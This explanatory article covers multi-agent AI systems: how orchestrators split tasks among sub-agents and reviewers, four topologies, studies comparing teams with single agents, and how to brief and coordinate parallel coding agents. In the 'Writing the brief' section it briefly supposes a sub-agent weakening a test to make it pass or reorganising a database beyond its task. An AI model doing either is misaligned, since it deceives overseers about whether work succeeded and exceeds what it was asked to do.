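# Multi-agent AI systems that split tasks among sub-agents and review each other's work

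## How a team of AI agents divides and checks a task

A multi-agent AI system is a group of language models that divide a job among themselves. Usually one model plans the job and assigns the parts, others do the parts, and still others check the result for mistakes. Two common uses are writing software and researching questions on the web. The Research feature in Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, works this way, and Devin, Cognition's coding product, can too.

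### The parts of the system

A language model on its own takes in text, returns text and stops. It keeps nothing between one call and the next. For longer tasks, engineers wrap the model in an ordinary program called a *harness*. The harness gives the model instructions and a list of tools, such as opening a file, running a command or searching the web. It carries out any tool call the model writes, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until some rule ends the run. The model and harness together make an *agent*. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines an agent as a language model that autonomously uses tools in a loop.

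People in the field do not agree on all of these terms. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the open AI software host Hugging Face, uses "harness" for the program that runs the loop and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions. The makers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, call everything around the model the harness. The difference matters mostly to people who train models.

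*Context* is all the input the model has when it takes its next step: the instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened, and the output of its commands. Context has a hard size limit, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and answers can get worse as it fills up.

An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. A *sub-agent* is an agent that another agent starts to do one part of the task, usually with its own context. Unlike a tool, which runs one function and returns, a sub-agent can reason, call tools and start its own sub-agents. A *reviewer* is an agent that reads finished work and reports faults in it.

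An *oracle* is a check outside the agents whose result people trust, such as a test suite or a program already known to be right. In some of the tasks in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026), coding agents had to rebuild a program from its description and could run the original to see what it did.

### One job, from request to approval

Suppose the owner of a small web shop asks a coding agent to add a login page. One agent could easily do this without a team, but the task is simple enough to follow as an example.

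The orchestrator first has to find out how the shop's code already handles customer accounts. It starts a sub-agent to answer only that question, because any files it opened itself would stay in its context for the rest of the job. The sub-agent reads through the code and sends back half a page, which is all the orchestrator sees. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) uses a very similar task, tracing how an existing service handles logins, as an example of the side tasks that pile up in a long session.

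Next comes the split. A worked example in Osmani (2026), in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, the write-up of a conference talk on coding agents, suggests how. There an orchestrator built a small bookmarks program with three sub-agents: one for the database, one for the rules that decide which input is valid, and one for the web addresses through which the program answers requests. The first two ran at the same time. The third waited until both had written a short report, then built on what the reports described. The login page comes apart along the same lines:

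- Agent A adds a table of users and stores their passwords in scrambled form.
- Agent B writes the rules, such as what a valid email address looks like and how many failed attempts lock an account.
- Agent C waits for A and B, then builds the form and the server code that connects it to their work.

Each agent works in its own copy of the code, so no agent overwrites a file another has open. When all three have finished, the orchestrator merges the copies and runs the shop's tests. One test submits the form with an empty password, and the site lets the visitor in. (Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the same fault to show how to grade a coding agent, with one test for an empty password and another for a missing one.) The orchestrator sends the failure back to agent B, which fixes the rule.

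The test serves as the oracle here because its result does not depend on any model's opinion of the code. But it covers only what somebody thought to test. Osmani warns that agents can write valid tests that miss the cases that matter. If agent B had misread the request and then written its own test, the code and the test would probably have shared the same misreading, and the test would have passed.

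The orchestrator opens a *pull request*, a proposed change to a code base that is submitted for review before it is merged. The reviewer reads the change with a *clean context*, which contains none of the other agents' conversation or reasoning. In Osmani's set-up, it can run the tests and a security scanner but cannot edit anything. Suppose it notices that the page shows "no such user" for an unknown address and "wrong password" for a known one, which lets a stranger find out who has an account at the shop. No test covered this. The orchestrator has the message changed, and the reviewer checks it again.

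Recall and precision measure how well a reviewer does this. *Recall* is the share of the real defects that a review finds. If the login change has four defects and the reviewer reports three of them, its recall is 75%. *Precision* is the share of a review's findings that are real defects. If the reviewer listed five findings and only those three were real, its precision is 60%. A reviewer can raise its recall by flagging everything, but someone then has to read all the findings.

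Finally, a person reads the pull request, the test results and the reviewer's notes, and decides whether to merge. Osmani considers this human review the safety system as long as agents produce code faster than anyone can verify it.

### Four topologies

In the login example, every message went through the orchestrator. This is one possible *topology*, the arrangement of who may send messages to whom. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes four topologies.

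In an **independent** system, the agents do not communicate. Each sends its output to a final step that combines the results. Kim and colleagues designed this step to join the outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so that any gain must come from the parallel work alone. On the login page, agent A might name a database column "email" while agent C writes code that looks for "username". Nothing in the system would catch the mismatch before the tests ran.

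In a **centralized** system, an orchestrator exchanges messages with every agent, and the agents don't communicate directly with each other. The orchestrator can detect that A and C disagree about the column and resolve the disagreement before either continues. However, every question has to wait for the orchestrator, and all the answers have to fit into its context.

A **decentralized** system has no orchestrator, and no single agent is responsible for the whole task. Any agent can message any other, and they exchange rounds of messages until they reach a consensus. If agent C needs to know what the column is called, it asks agent A directly. A team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might communicate, so a team of three has three pairs and a team of ten has 45.

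A **hybrid** system keeps the orchestrator but also lets agents send some messages directly to each other. Claude Code's experimental Agent Teams feature works roughly this way. In Osmani's demonstration, a lead agent set up the tasks, and the agent that wrote the server code directly told the agent that wrote the page which address to call and what it would return. For the login page, A could tell C the column name in one message while the orchestrator kept track of which agents were waiting for others. Kim and colleagues found that this arrangement produced the most message traffic of the four.

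### Why anyone splits the work

Many developers should not split a task among several agents. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, from January 2026, describes customers who spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs and then found that better instructions to a single agent worked just as well. It names three situations in which Anthropic has seen several agents do consistently better than one. These are a company's observations about its own customers and products, but they at least suggest where several agents might help.

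The first is limited context. Anthropic's example is a customer-service agent that must look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens to its context, nearly all irrelevant to the fault. A sub-agent can read the history and pass on only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. The orchestrator above saved context the same way when it sent a sub-agent to read the account code.

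The second is parallel work, which can save time but doesn't always. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that running searches side by side cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. In January 2026 it wrote that multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent. Both can be true because the first finding compares parallel searches with the same searches run one after another, while the second compares a team with a single agent that would have done far less searching. Anthropic concludes that the main gain is thoroughness.

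The third reason to split a task among agents is specialization, because each agent can have its own tools and instructions. An agent with twenty or more tools often picks the wrong one, and some instructions are hard to combine. For example, a company may want the agent that answers customers to be patient and the agent that inspects code to be strict.

One can add to these a second look at the result, which the reviewer provided for the login page. An agent that has worked for hours has its own earlier choices in its context at every step. A reviewer with a clean context sees only the change and has to work out from the code what it does. It is less clear whether this requires a second agent. Zhang found that a single agent also did better when it periodically began a new session with an empty conversation, and that telling one model to start by examining the reference program recovered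 most of the improvement sub-agents had brought on hard tasks.

AI companies charge by the token, so a multi-agent system costs more to run than a single agent. Anthropic says it uses three to ten times as many tokens on an equivalent task. In the company's 2025 figures, a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a single agent about 4 times as many, a ratio of nearly four. Kim and colleagues measured performance ranging from 81% better than a single agent to 70% worse, depending on the kind of task and how the agents were connected.

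### How opinion moved

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), published by Cognition on 12 June 2025, argues against the multi-agent approach. In its hypothetical example, an orchestrator has to build a copy of the mobile game *Flappy Bird* and assigns the background to one sub-agent and the bird to another. The first mistakenly produces scenery in the style of *Super Mario*, and the second makes a bird that does not move like the one in the game. The orchestrator then has to combine two parts that do not fit together.

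Yan thought that showing both sub-agents the original request would not be enough to fix this. In real use, the request has usually grown out of a long conversation, and any detail of it may affect how a part should look, so the agents would need the full record of what came before. Even then, neither could see what the other was doing at that moment. With every action, an agent makes some choice that nobody specified, about style or an edge case, and two agents working in parallel will choose differently. He recommended having a single agent do the whole job in one continuous context, with a second model to compress the history when it grew too long.

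Anthropic's account of its research system, published the next day, describes a lead agent that plans the research, starts several sub-agents that search in parallel, reads their findings and decides whether to send out more. In Anthropic's internal test, this system beat a single agent by 90%. Willison (2025), a software developer who had been sceptical, wrote a day later that he was "sold on multi-agent LLM systems now."

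The two posts disagree less than their titles suggest. Anthropic's sub-agents searched and reported, so they had to make few unstated choices that could conflict in a shared product. Anthropic's post also says that most coding tasks offer less parallel work than research, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating with each other in real time. Yan did not object to Claude Code's sub-agents of the time, which usually answered questions and did not write code.

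Ten months later Cognition revised its position. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reported on 22 April that "a narrower class" of systems now worked in the company's products. In these systems only one agent changes the code, and the others advise it or review its work. This *single-writer rule* directly addresses the *Flappy Bird* objection, since a single writer cannot contradict another writer's unstated choices. Yan still saw little real use of systems in which many agents write at once, and he called free-form swarms of negotiating agents mostly a distraction. Because Cognition sells the products, this report of its own experience is not an independent test. In a talk a month earlier, Osmani was more hopeful about parallel writers, provided that each agent has its own files.

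Swarms have kept growing. In late 2026, researchers at the start-up investor Y Combinator and at Olam Labs put 50 agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol into the building game *Minecraft* and gave them three hours to found a thriving civilization. The colony did not thrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*. Zombies overran many of the agents on the first night, the survivors dropped many of their ambitious plans, and four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal. The researchers said it reminded them of working with coding agents.

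One run of a game does not prove much, and the same researchers pointed to swarms of a thousand agents that had recently solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. The two jobs differ because a proof can be checked, while nobody had written a test for a thriving civilization. Yan had already noticed that the showcase projects of early 2026, including a web browser and a compiler built by large groups of agents, came with a simple test of success. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argued more generally that autumn, from the experiments available so far, that extra agents mostly help a system get through many problems faster and do much less to help it solve harder ones.

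## Deciding whether to split a task

Anthropic's research system clearly beat a single agent in the company's own test, but a team of agents also uses several times as many tokens. Some of the gain may come from the extra tokens rather than the division of labour. To decide whether to split a task, a developer needs a comparison in which both sides have the same tools and roughly the same token budget. Kim and colleagues set out to provide one.

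### Where teams gained and where they lost

The study compared a single agent with teams in each of the four topologies. Its first version, from December 2025, tested these five arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks (sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring), for a total of 180 configurations. A 2026 revision added two software benchmarks with eight models, bringing the total to 260. The teams usually had three sub-agents. The strongest models in the main experiment were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025.

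Finance-Agent has 50 questions of the kind an entry-level analyst might get. The other three original benchmarks have 100 tasks each. Workbench involves office tasks such as handling email and calendars, BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers are spread across several websites, and PlanCraft involves making items in *Minecraft* from a given inventory. The table gives the average share of tasks solved, rounded to whole percentages.

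| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Workbench | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| PlanCraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

The largest gain over a single agent was 80.8%, by the centralized team on financial analysis, and the largest loss was 70.0%, by the independent team on PlanCraft. Hybrid teams also did well on finance and badly on PlanCraft. In the first version, the average change across all teams was −3.5%, with a margin of error from −18.6% to +25.7%, so a developer who added agents without looking at the task could not have counted on a gain.

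The traces, which are step-by-step records of individual runs, help explain the gap. In a PlanCraft run, a single agent looked up an item's recipe, moved the materials onto the crafting grid and made the item. A centralized team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents. Looking up a recipe takes one step and the inventory is already visible, so only the crafting was real work. The team used its budget on messages that the task hardly required.

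On a question about a company merger, the single agent searched the news and then the company's official filings, but searched neither in depth. The centralized team assigned one agent to the news and the regulators, one to the filings, and one to the effects on the business, and the orchestrator combined their findings. None of the three agents had to wait for another's answer. In PlanCraft, by contrast, every action changes the inventory that the next action uses.

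It would be easy to put this down to difficulty, but the researchers also scored each benchmark for complexity on a scale from 0 to 1, and Finance-Agent got 0.41 and PlanCraft 0.42. The scores are almost the same and the results are opposite. What differs is whether the work comes apart. (The complexity scores are not independent evidence for much else, because the researchers set them partly by looking at how teams had performed.)

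### The 45% rule

The study's best-supported finding is that extra agents stop paying once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. The researchers derived this figure from a regression, an equation fitted to the results that predicts the success rate from properties of the model, the task and the team. In the first version, two of its terms contain the logarithm of the number of agents, *n*. Leaving out everything else, they add

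(0.063 − 0.408 × *P*) × log(1 + *n*)

to the predicted success, where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. More agents raise the prediction as long as the bracket is positive. It reaches zero at *P* = 0.063/0.408 ≈ 0.154, which the researchers converted back into a success rate of about 45%. The conversion depends on the tasks and models in their sample, so the figure is not a constant of nature.

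It makes sense, though, that a team helps less when a single agent already does well. If the agent solves 80 tasks out of 100, a team can solve at most 20 more, compared with 65 more if the agent solves 35. The team also has the overhead of coordinating on all 100.

The two software benchmarks test the rule. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix reported faults in real programs, and in Terminal-Bench, they carry out tasks on a computer's command line. The researchers report that the rule fits 94% of the model-benchmark pairings. In the nine pairings where the single agent solved at least 45% of the tasks, the best of the four teams beat it only once, raising GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified from 65% to 70%. In all nine pairings below 45%, at least one team beat the single agent.

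The evidence below the line is weaker than it looks because the researchers used only 20 tasks from each of these benchmarks. One extra success adds five percentage points, and the best of four teams will often come out a task or two ahead by luck. The reported margins of error are about 20 points in each direction. A low single-agent score also doesn't mean that every kind of team will help. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5 mini solved 30% of tasks alone, 45% as an independent team and 15% as a centralized one. On BrowseComp-Plus, single agents solved 32%, well below the line, and the best topology added only three points.

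The full equation is a much weaker guide than the 45% rule. Its cross-validated R², the share of variation in results it explains on data not used to fit it, was 0.513 in the first version. This fell to 0.373 when the researchers added the software benchmarks, or 0.413 with a better measure of model ability.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless report that the equation picks the best arrangement for 87% of unseen configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice among the five. The two results are compatible, since an equation can rank five options correctly while getting all their scores wrong. But these unseen configurations came from benchmarks used to fit the equation. The researchers also tried it on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that the hybrid team would score highest with all three models, but a centralized or decentralized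 team did each time.

The 45% rule held up better in that test. GPT-5.2 solved 45% alone and gained only 7% from its best team, while the two Gemini models solved 36% and 34% alone and gained about 40%. The rule also still held after a statistical correction for drawing 260 configurations from only six benchmarks.

In a January 2026 post about the first version, Kim and colleagues described another prominent finding, a "tool-coordination trade-off" in which team performance suffers more as a task requires more tools. The revised paper treats this only as a pattern in the data. Workbench, which had the most tools at 16, fits the pattern poorly because the decentralized team did slightly better there than a single agent.

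### What the error figures measure

The study's most quoted numbers concern *error amplification*. In the January post, Kim and colleagues wrote that independent teams amplified errors by 17.2 times and that an orchestrator contained this to 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, because single agents failed on 53.4% of the tasks in the first version. Even a team that failed on every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often.

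The revised paper separates two measures of amplification. *Task-level* amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's failure rate, and is only about 1.1 to 1.3. *Trace-level* amplification compares the errors in the text that agents produce during a run. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level, as are 7.8 for decentralized teams and 5.1 for hybrid teams. The average success rates give ratios similar to the task-level ones. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of the tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's rate, and the other three topologies failed about as often as a single agent.

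A mistake in an agent's trace may not reach the final answer, because an orchestrator can discard it or another agent can correct it. In the study, teams with some way of checking each other made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Centralized teams were especially good at retaining facts established earlier in the run, losing them in 8.3% of cases, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. Communication also introduced errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which affected 1.8% of cases in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

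Amplification on its own did not significantly predict success. In the first version, it appeared to do more harm on tasks with many tools, but this effect disappeared in the revision. A link between amplification and the single agent's success rate remained, but it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of effects tested. The regression is also poorly suited to this question because it uses one fixed value for amplification and one for coordination overhead in each topology, which leaves only five cases for telling the two apart.

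For a developer, the ranking of the topologies matters more than the multipliers. A team is safer when an agent compares the parts before combining them.

### What a team costs per solved task

*Coordination overhead* is the extra work a team does compared with one agent on the same task. The researchers put it at 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralized, 285% for centralized and 515% for hybrid ones. They also say they matched the budgets of teams and single agents, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per run. If the budgets were the same, it is not clear what extra work these percentages measure.

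It counts turns, where one turn is a single exchange in which a model reasons and responds. The formula is

overhead = (*T*<sub>team</sub> − *T*<sub>single</sub>) / *T*<sub>single</sub>

and a single agent took 7.2 turns on average while a centralized team took 27.7. That gives (27.7 − 7.2)/7.2 = 2.85, or 285%. The other published percentages follow from the turn counts in the same way.

Suppose a firm has 100 finance questions. A single agent would take 720 turns to solve about 35 of them, or 21 turns per solved question. A centralized team would take 2,770 turns to solve about 63, or 44 turns per solved question. If every turn costs the same, the team costs about 2.1 times as much per solved question. The 28 additional answers require 2,050 more turns, or about 73 each. On PlanCraft, where the team solves half as many tasks as the single agent, it costs nearly eight times as much per solved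 task by the same calculation.

This is only an illustration. The overhead is an average over benchmarks, so the finance teams may have needed more or fewer turns, and turns vary in length. If the total token budgets really were equal, the team's turns were shorter, and it would have cost less per solved finance question than the single agent. However, the researchers also report that a centralized team had about a third as many successes per token as a single agent, so the matched budgets apparently did not include every token the team used.

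The finance comparison may also have favored the multi-agent system. The paper describes giving single agents proportionally more rounds of reasoning to make the comparison fair, but its appendix lists a limit of ten steps for a single agent, while three sub-agents with three steps each in up to five rounds could take 45. If those limits applied to the finance questions, part of the 81% gain may come from extra searching that one agent could also have done in a longer run.

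Larger teams need even more turns. A curve that the researchers fitted to their turn counts predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, although most of the teams in their data had only three or four agents. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and centralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five.

### Finding where a task comes apart

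All these figures are averages over whole benchmarks, but a developer has to decide whether to split a particular task. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) examine individual runs to find points where a split would do no harm.

They treat a run as a series of steps. A later step *depends* on an earlier one if deleting the earlier step from the agent's history would make the later action noticeably worse. Drawing a line for each dependency turns the run into a network. A *bridge edge* is a line whose removal splits the network in two, so one piece needs only a single result from the other. An orchestrator can hand over such a piece with a short message. In the login example, the half page about the shop's customer accounts was such a result, because nobody needed the rest of what the sub-agent had read.

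Splitting a task at a bridge also reduces how much context the agents have to reread. Suppose a run has 20 steps and each adds a page to the history. A single agent rereads no pages at the first step, one at the second and 19 at the last, for a total of 190. Two agents with ten steps each reread 45 pages apiece. If the second agent also carries one page from the first through all ten of its steps, the total is 100. Yuan and colleagues prove that splitting at a bridge never increases the total amount reread, provided that the whole run is known in advance. In practice it never is, so an orchestrator has to guess where the bridges will be.

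At each step of a run, the program SAIGE estimates which later steps will need the result. If there is only one, and the link to it looks like a bridge, SAIGE starts a sub-agent for the work on the other side. The parent agent waits for the answer and tries again if the sub-agent fails. Agents fetch each other's results only when they need them.

Yuan and colleagues compared SAIGE with a single agent and with three earlier multi-agent methods, all on the same harness, with at most four agents. Two benchmarks involve software tasks, which are command-line jobs (Terminal Bench 2.1) and writing a whole code library from a description (NL2Repo). The others involve research reports (Deep Research Bench II) and everyday assistant tasks (AgentIF-OneDay). Each cell below gives scores out of 100, first for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and then for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

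| Benchmark | Single agent | Three earlier methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 76.7 / 77.1 | 67.5–71.5 / 69.1–73.1 | 75.5 / 75.1 |
| NL2Repo | 48.7 / 54.1 | 41.0–47.4 / 45.4–52.3 | 49.2 / 53.3 |
| Deep Research Bench II | 51.5 / 52.8 | 48.4–54.4 / 50.9–54.2 | 55.2 / 55.7 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | 53.6 / 62.3 | 52.7–65.9 / 62.8–67.2 | 71.8 / 74.4 |

On the software tasks, every earlier method did worse than a single agent with both models, and SAIGE did about as well as the single agent. On research and everyday tasks, splitting usually helped. Yuan and colleagues explain the difference by the number of bridges. In a software run, later steps often need files and results from much earlier ones, so there are few places to split the task cleanly. In an everyday task, most steps depend only on the ones just before them. They illustrate this with one run from each kind of task,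 which is too few to show how general the pattern is.

These results fit poorly with a fixed 45% threshold. Single agents scored between 51 and 63 on the research and everyday tasks, and SAIGE still added 3 to 18 points. The two studies' scores are not quite comparable, because these count points on a marking scheme, and a report can earn half the points without fully answering the question. Even so, when a task divides cleanly, a team may improve results even if a single agent already scores well above 45%.

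SAIGE is the researchers' own method, and it isn't clear how much of its advantage comes from finding bridges. On the everyday tasks with DeepSeek's model, its predicted bridges had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.66. TDAG, one of the earlier methods, had about the same F1 but scored 12 points lower on the tasks. Yuan and colleagues point out that SAIGE's predictions were more precise, and that precision tracked the task score more closely than recall did. SAIGE's way of fetching results also matters, since the score fell from 71.8 to 66.2 with it switched off.

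SAIGE's score also depended on the maximum number of agents, and on the everyday tasks it peaked with a limit of four. Those tasks had 2.82 bridges on average, and cutting three bridges leaves four pieces. The score was 62.5 with a limit of two and 64.0 with a limit of six, and SAIGE used nearly twice as many tokens with a limit of six as with a limit of four.

Splitting a task in the wrong place can stop the work altogether. On the software benchmarks, low-scoring runs of multi-agent methods were more likely to end in what Yuan and colleagues call a local deadlock, where agents wait on each other in a circle. On the research and everyday tasks, single agents more often stopped too early because they lost track of the remaining steps as their context filled up.

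In one deadlocked run, the agents had to build the game *Doom* for a particular processor type so that it would run on the task's simulator. The simulator's code determined how the program had to arrange its memory, but the team's plan didn't connect this to the build settings, so the agent in charge of the build chose them without taking it into account. That agent kept adjusting settings unrelated to the fault, while a second agent kept rebuilding and testing the game, waiting for a working version. A single agent with the whole history would have had the memory layout in its context before the first build.

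Some programming is less tightly connected. Sub-agents helped on the hard tasks in Zhang's coding experiments, and a large group of agents has built a working C compiler. A developer therefore has to consider the particular job, not just its category.

### Questions to ask before splitting

1. How often does one agent already succeed? It is worth running a single agent on a sample of similar tasks before designing a team. A sample of 20 is too small to tell 45% from 60%, but it will show whether the agent solves nearly everything or almost nothing. If it solves nearly everything, there is little left for a team to win.

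2. What does each part need from the others? If the answer fits in a short note, the part can go to a sub-agent. If the note keeps growing, or if one part will change what another is working from, the two belong with the same agent.

3. How many parts are there? A job with two natural pieces has no use for six agents, however cheap they are.

4. Would one agent do as well with more time? The fair rival to a team is a single agent with the same total allowance of steps and tokens. If that agent catches up, the developer can have the gain without the coordination.

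5. Who will notice if the parts disagree? This can be an orchestrator, another agent or a test, but it has to act before the results are combined. If nobody can do it, the independent teams' results on PlanCraft and BrowseComp-Plus are a reason not to split.

6. What is one more solved task worth? A bank checking a merger may gladly pay several times the usual price for an answer it would otherwise not get. A help desk with thousands of routine questions a day probably would not, and might do better to send only the failures to a team.

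## Dividing the work and keeping parallel agents from colliding

When a developer splits a job, several agents may change the same project at the same time. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a count of 33,596 pull requests from coding agents, 79% of which were open at the same time as another agent's. In the paper's test merges of such pull requests, about 20% of pairs from the same agent product had text conflicts. The sample was not random, so the share across all projects may differ.

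### Why good parts fail together

Most software teams combine changes with Git, a program that tracks every version of the code. If two agents have rewritten the same lines, Git reports a *merge conflict*, and an agent or a person has to choose between the versions. It is worse when two changes merge without a conflict but don't work together, because Git doesn't report the problem.

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example with a list of prices. One agent adds a cache, which keeps a copy of each price so that the program doesn't have to read the database every time. The agent also changes the existing update function to delete the copy whenever a price changes. Meanwhile, a second agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, writing straight to the database. Each change works on its own, and Git merges them without a conflict. But if a customer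 looks up a product at 100 and a bulk update then lowers it to 80, the next customer still sees 100. The first agent's change requires every price update to clear the cache, but the second agent had no access to that requirement.

In Yan's *Flappy Bird* example, one agent had misunderstood its task. Here both agents did their jobs correctly, and their unstated choices still clashed.

Xia and colleagues measured such failures in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. They counted a test only if it passed with each change alone and failed with both together. In one experiment, a script renamed a helper function, added a required argument or changed what the function returned, while GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old version. The combination failed in 105 of 108 runs. In a second experiment, agents redid pairs of real pull requests from Django's history, and only one of 834 runs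 failed.

Neither figure measures how often this happens in practice. The scripted changes made a clash almost certain, and Django's developers had probably already made the historical pairs compatible when they reviewed them. A more useful result is that 82% of runs in the scripted experiment succeeded when the agent got a short message describing the other change. The researchers generated that message from the change itself, so it was complete and correct.

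Agents left to write their own messages do much worse. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents two features to build that touched the same code and let them message each other freely. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 got both features working about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both. Pairs spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating, which reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly change how often they succeeded.

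The agents mostly discussed where to edit. In one case, they correctly divided the lines of a file but never discussed which values their code should use. The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent received its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist.

Early planning seemed to reduce merge conflicts, at least. Pairs that exchanged a plan in the first message had conflicts in 29% of runs, compared with 52% for the others, and the pattern held at nearly every level of difficulty. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may coordinate better. Still, it seems unwise to rely on agents to work out a plan after they have started.

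### Settling the plan before the agents start

The orchestrator can make those agreements for them. It looks for parts that can each have their own tests, decides what the parts will call the things they share, and gives each agent files that no other agent may change. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, treats this as a scheduling problem. Every part *i* has a set of files it will change, *S*<sub>*i*</sub>, and a set of things it uses from elsewhere, *U*<sub>*i*</sub>. Two parts *i* and *j* can run side by side without editing the same file if

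*S*<sub>*i*</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>*j*</sub> = ∅

which means that no file is in both sets. If *S*<sub>*i*</sub> and *U*<sub>*j*</sub> overlap, then part *j* relies on something that part *i* is changing, so part *i* has to merge first. For the login page, the plan might look like this:

| Agent | Job | Files it may change | What it uses from the others | Merge order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Table of users | Database file | Nothing | 1 |
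| B | Login rules | Rules file | Nothing | 2 |
| C | Form and server code | Page and server files | A's column names, B's function | 3 |

After each merge, the orchestrator runs the tests on the combined code. If they pass after A is merged but fail after B, it can start looking for the problem in B's changes. When all three parts are merged, it tests the whole page by logging in as a customer would.

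Muku tested a planner of this kind on a job in which one agent renamed an invoice field from "amount", in dollars, to "amountCents", while another had to write code that added up the invoices. With Claude Opus 4.8, the result worked in none of 15 runs without coordination, and in none when the second agent got only a vague warning that a teammate might be editing something. It worked in all 15 when the second agent got the plan. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded with the plan in three of five runs.

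This is one researcher's test of their own tool, and the plan contained the exact new field name, so the result mostly shows that agents do better when told what will change. A person also had to list the files for each part. Such a plan would probably fail in the price example, because the cache did not exist yet and nobody could have listed it among the things the bulk update relied on. An orchestrator therefore has to account for shared rules as well as shared files.

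### Writing the brief

A sub-agent with its own context knows only what its instructions and the code tell it. Consider this brief for agent B:

> Write the validation for the new login page and make sure the tests pass.

It leaves agent B to guess what its function will receive and what it should return. The agent may decide to reorganize the database because that would make its own job easier. It could even make the tests pass by weakening one of them. A better brief would be:

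> Write the function that allows or refuses a login attempt. Refuse an empty email address or password, and refuse everything after five failed logins. Change only the rules file and its tests. Add no new libraries, leave no unfinished functions, and do not weaken or delete an existing test. Three things are already decided: the server will pass the function the email address, whether the password matched, and the number of failed logins; the function will return only "allowed" or "refused"; and the page must not reveal which addresses have accounts. Submit the finished code with a note of no more than half a page, listing every choice you made that this brief does not cover and anything you found that could affect the database or the page. Finish when the tests pass. Stop and report if you need to change another agent's file, or if the tests still fail after eight attempts.

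The note on choices matters because no brief can cover every decision. If agent B decides to ignore capitalization when comparing addresses, agents A and C need to know.

The limit of eight attempts comes from Osmani, who also has the agent write down before each retry what failed and whether it is repeating itself. If it hits the same error three or more times, he recommends giving the task to a fresh agent. He also has agents submit a plan before they write any code. In his demonstration, the lead agent sent back a plan for letting users mark favorites because it left out the step that would update the existing database. A mistake in a plan takes much less work to fix than the same mistake in three agents' code. The limits in a brief are only instructions, so the harness has to enforce permissions and spending caps.

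### One writer, or several under a manager

A developer can avoid most of this by following the single-writer rule, which lets only one agent change the code. On the login page, that agent would write the table, the rules and the form in turn. This would take longer, but the agent would already know the column's name when it wrote the form. The CooperBench results support the single-writer rule for features that overlap heavily.

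The single-writer rule becomes harder to follow as jobs grow. Yan says that for features that need ten pull requests, or migrations that affect a dozen services, Cognition lets a manager agent split the work among child agents and combine their results. This stretches the rule, because the children presumably write code too, though each has its own piece. Yan reports that making this work took more effort than Cognition had expected.

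Managers gave instructions that were too detailed, which did harm when they didn't know the code well. Suppose the orchestrator hasn't read the shop's code and orders agent A to create a table called "users". If the shop already keeps everyone's email address in a table called "customers", an agent that follows the order would leave the shop with two lists of the same people. The brief above therefore specifies exactly what the function returns but lets the agent decide how to write it.

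Managers also assumed that their sub-agents could see what they could see. For example, a sub-agent can't follow the instruction "Use the format we agreed on" if it hasn't read the conversation where that format was chosen.

Finally, child agents often failed to share what they learned with each other. If agent A is working on the database and discovers that several family members share one email address, agent B should not treat the address as unique. But nothing in agent A's task requires it to tell anyone else. Yan thinks models don't pass on such discoveries by default because their training never required it. He gives no figures for how often any of these faults occurred, and he says Cognition is still working on all of them.

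### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a project with no manager in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Anthropic, February 2026). Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions for a processor. Carlini wanted one that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agents worked for two weeks without internet access. They used nearly 2,000 sessions, wrote 100,000 lines of code and cost just under $20,000.

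The harness ran in a loop, starting a new session with an empty context each time an agent finished one. Each agent had its own copy of the code and sent finished work to a shared copy.

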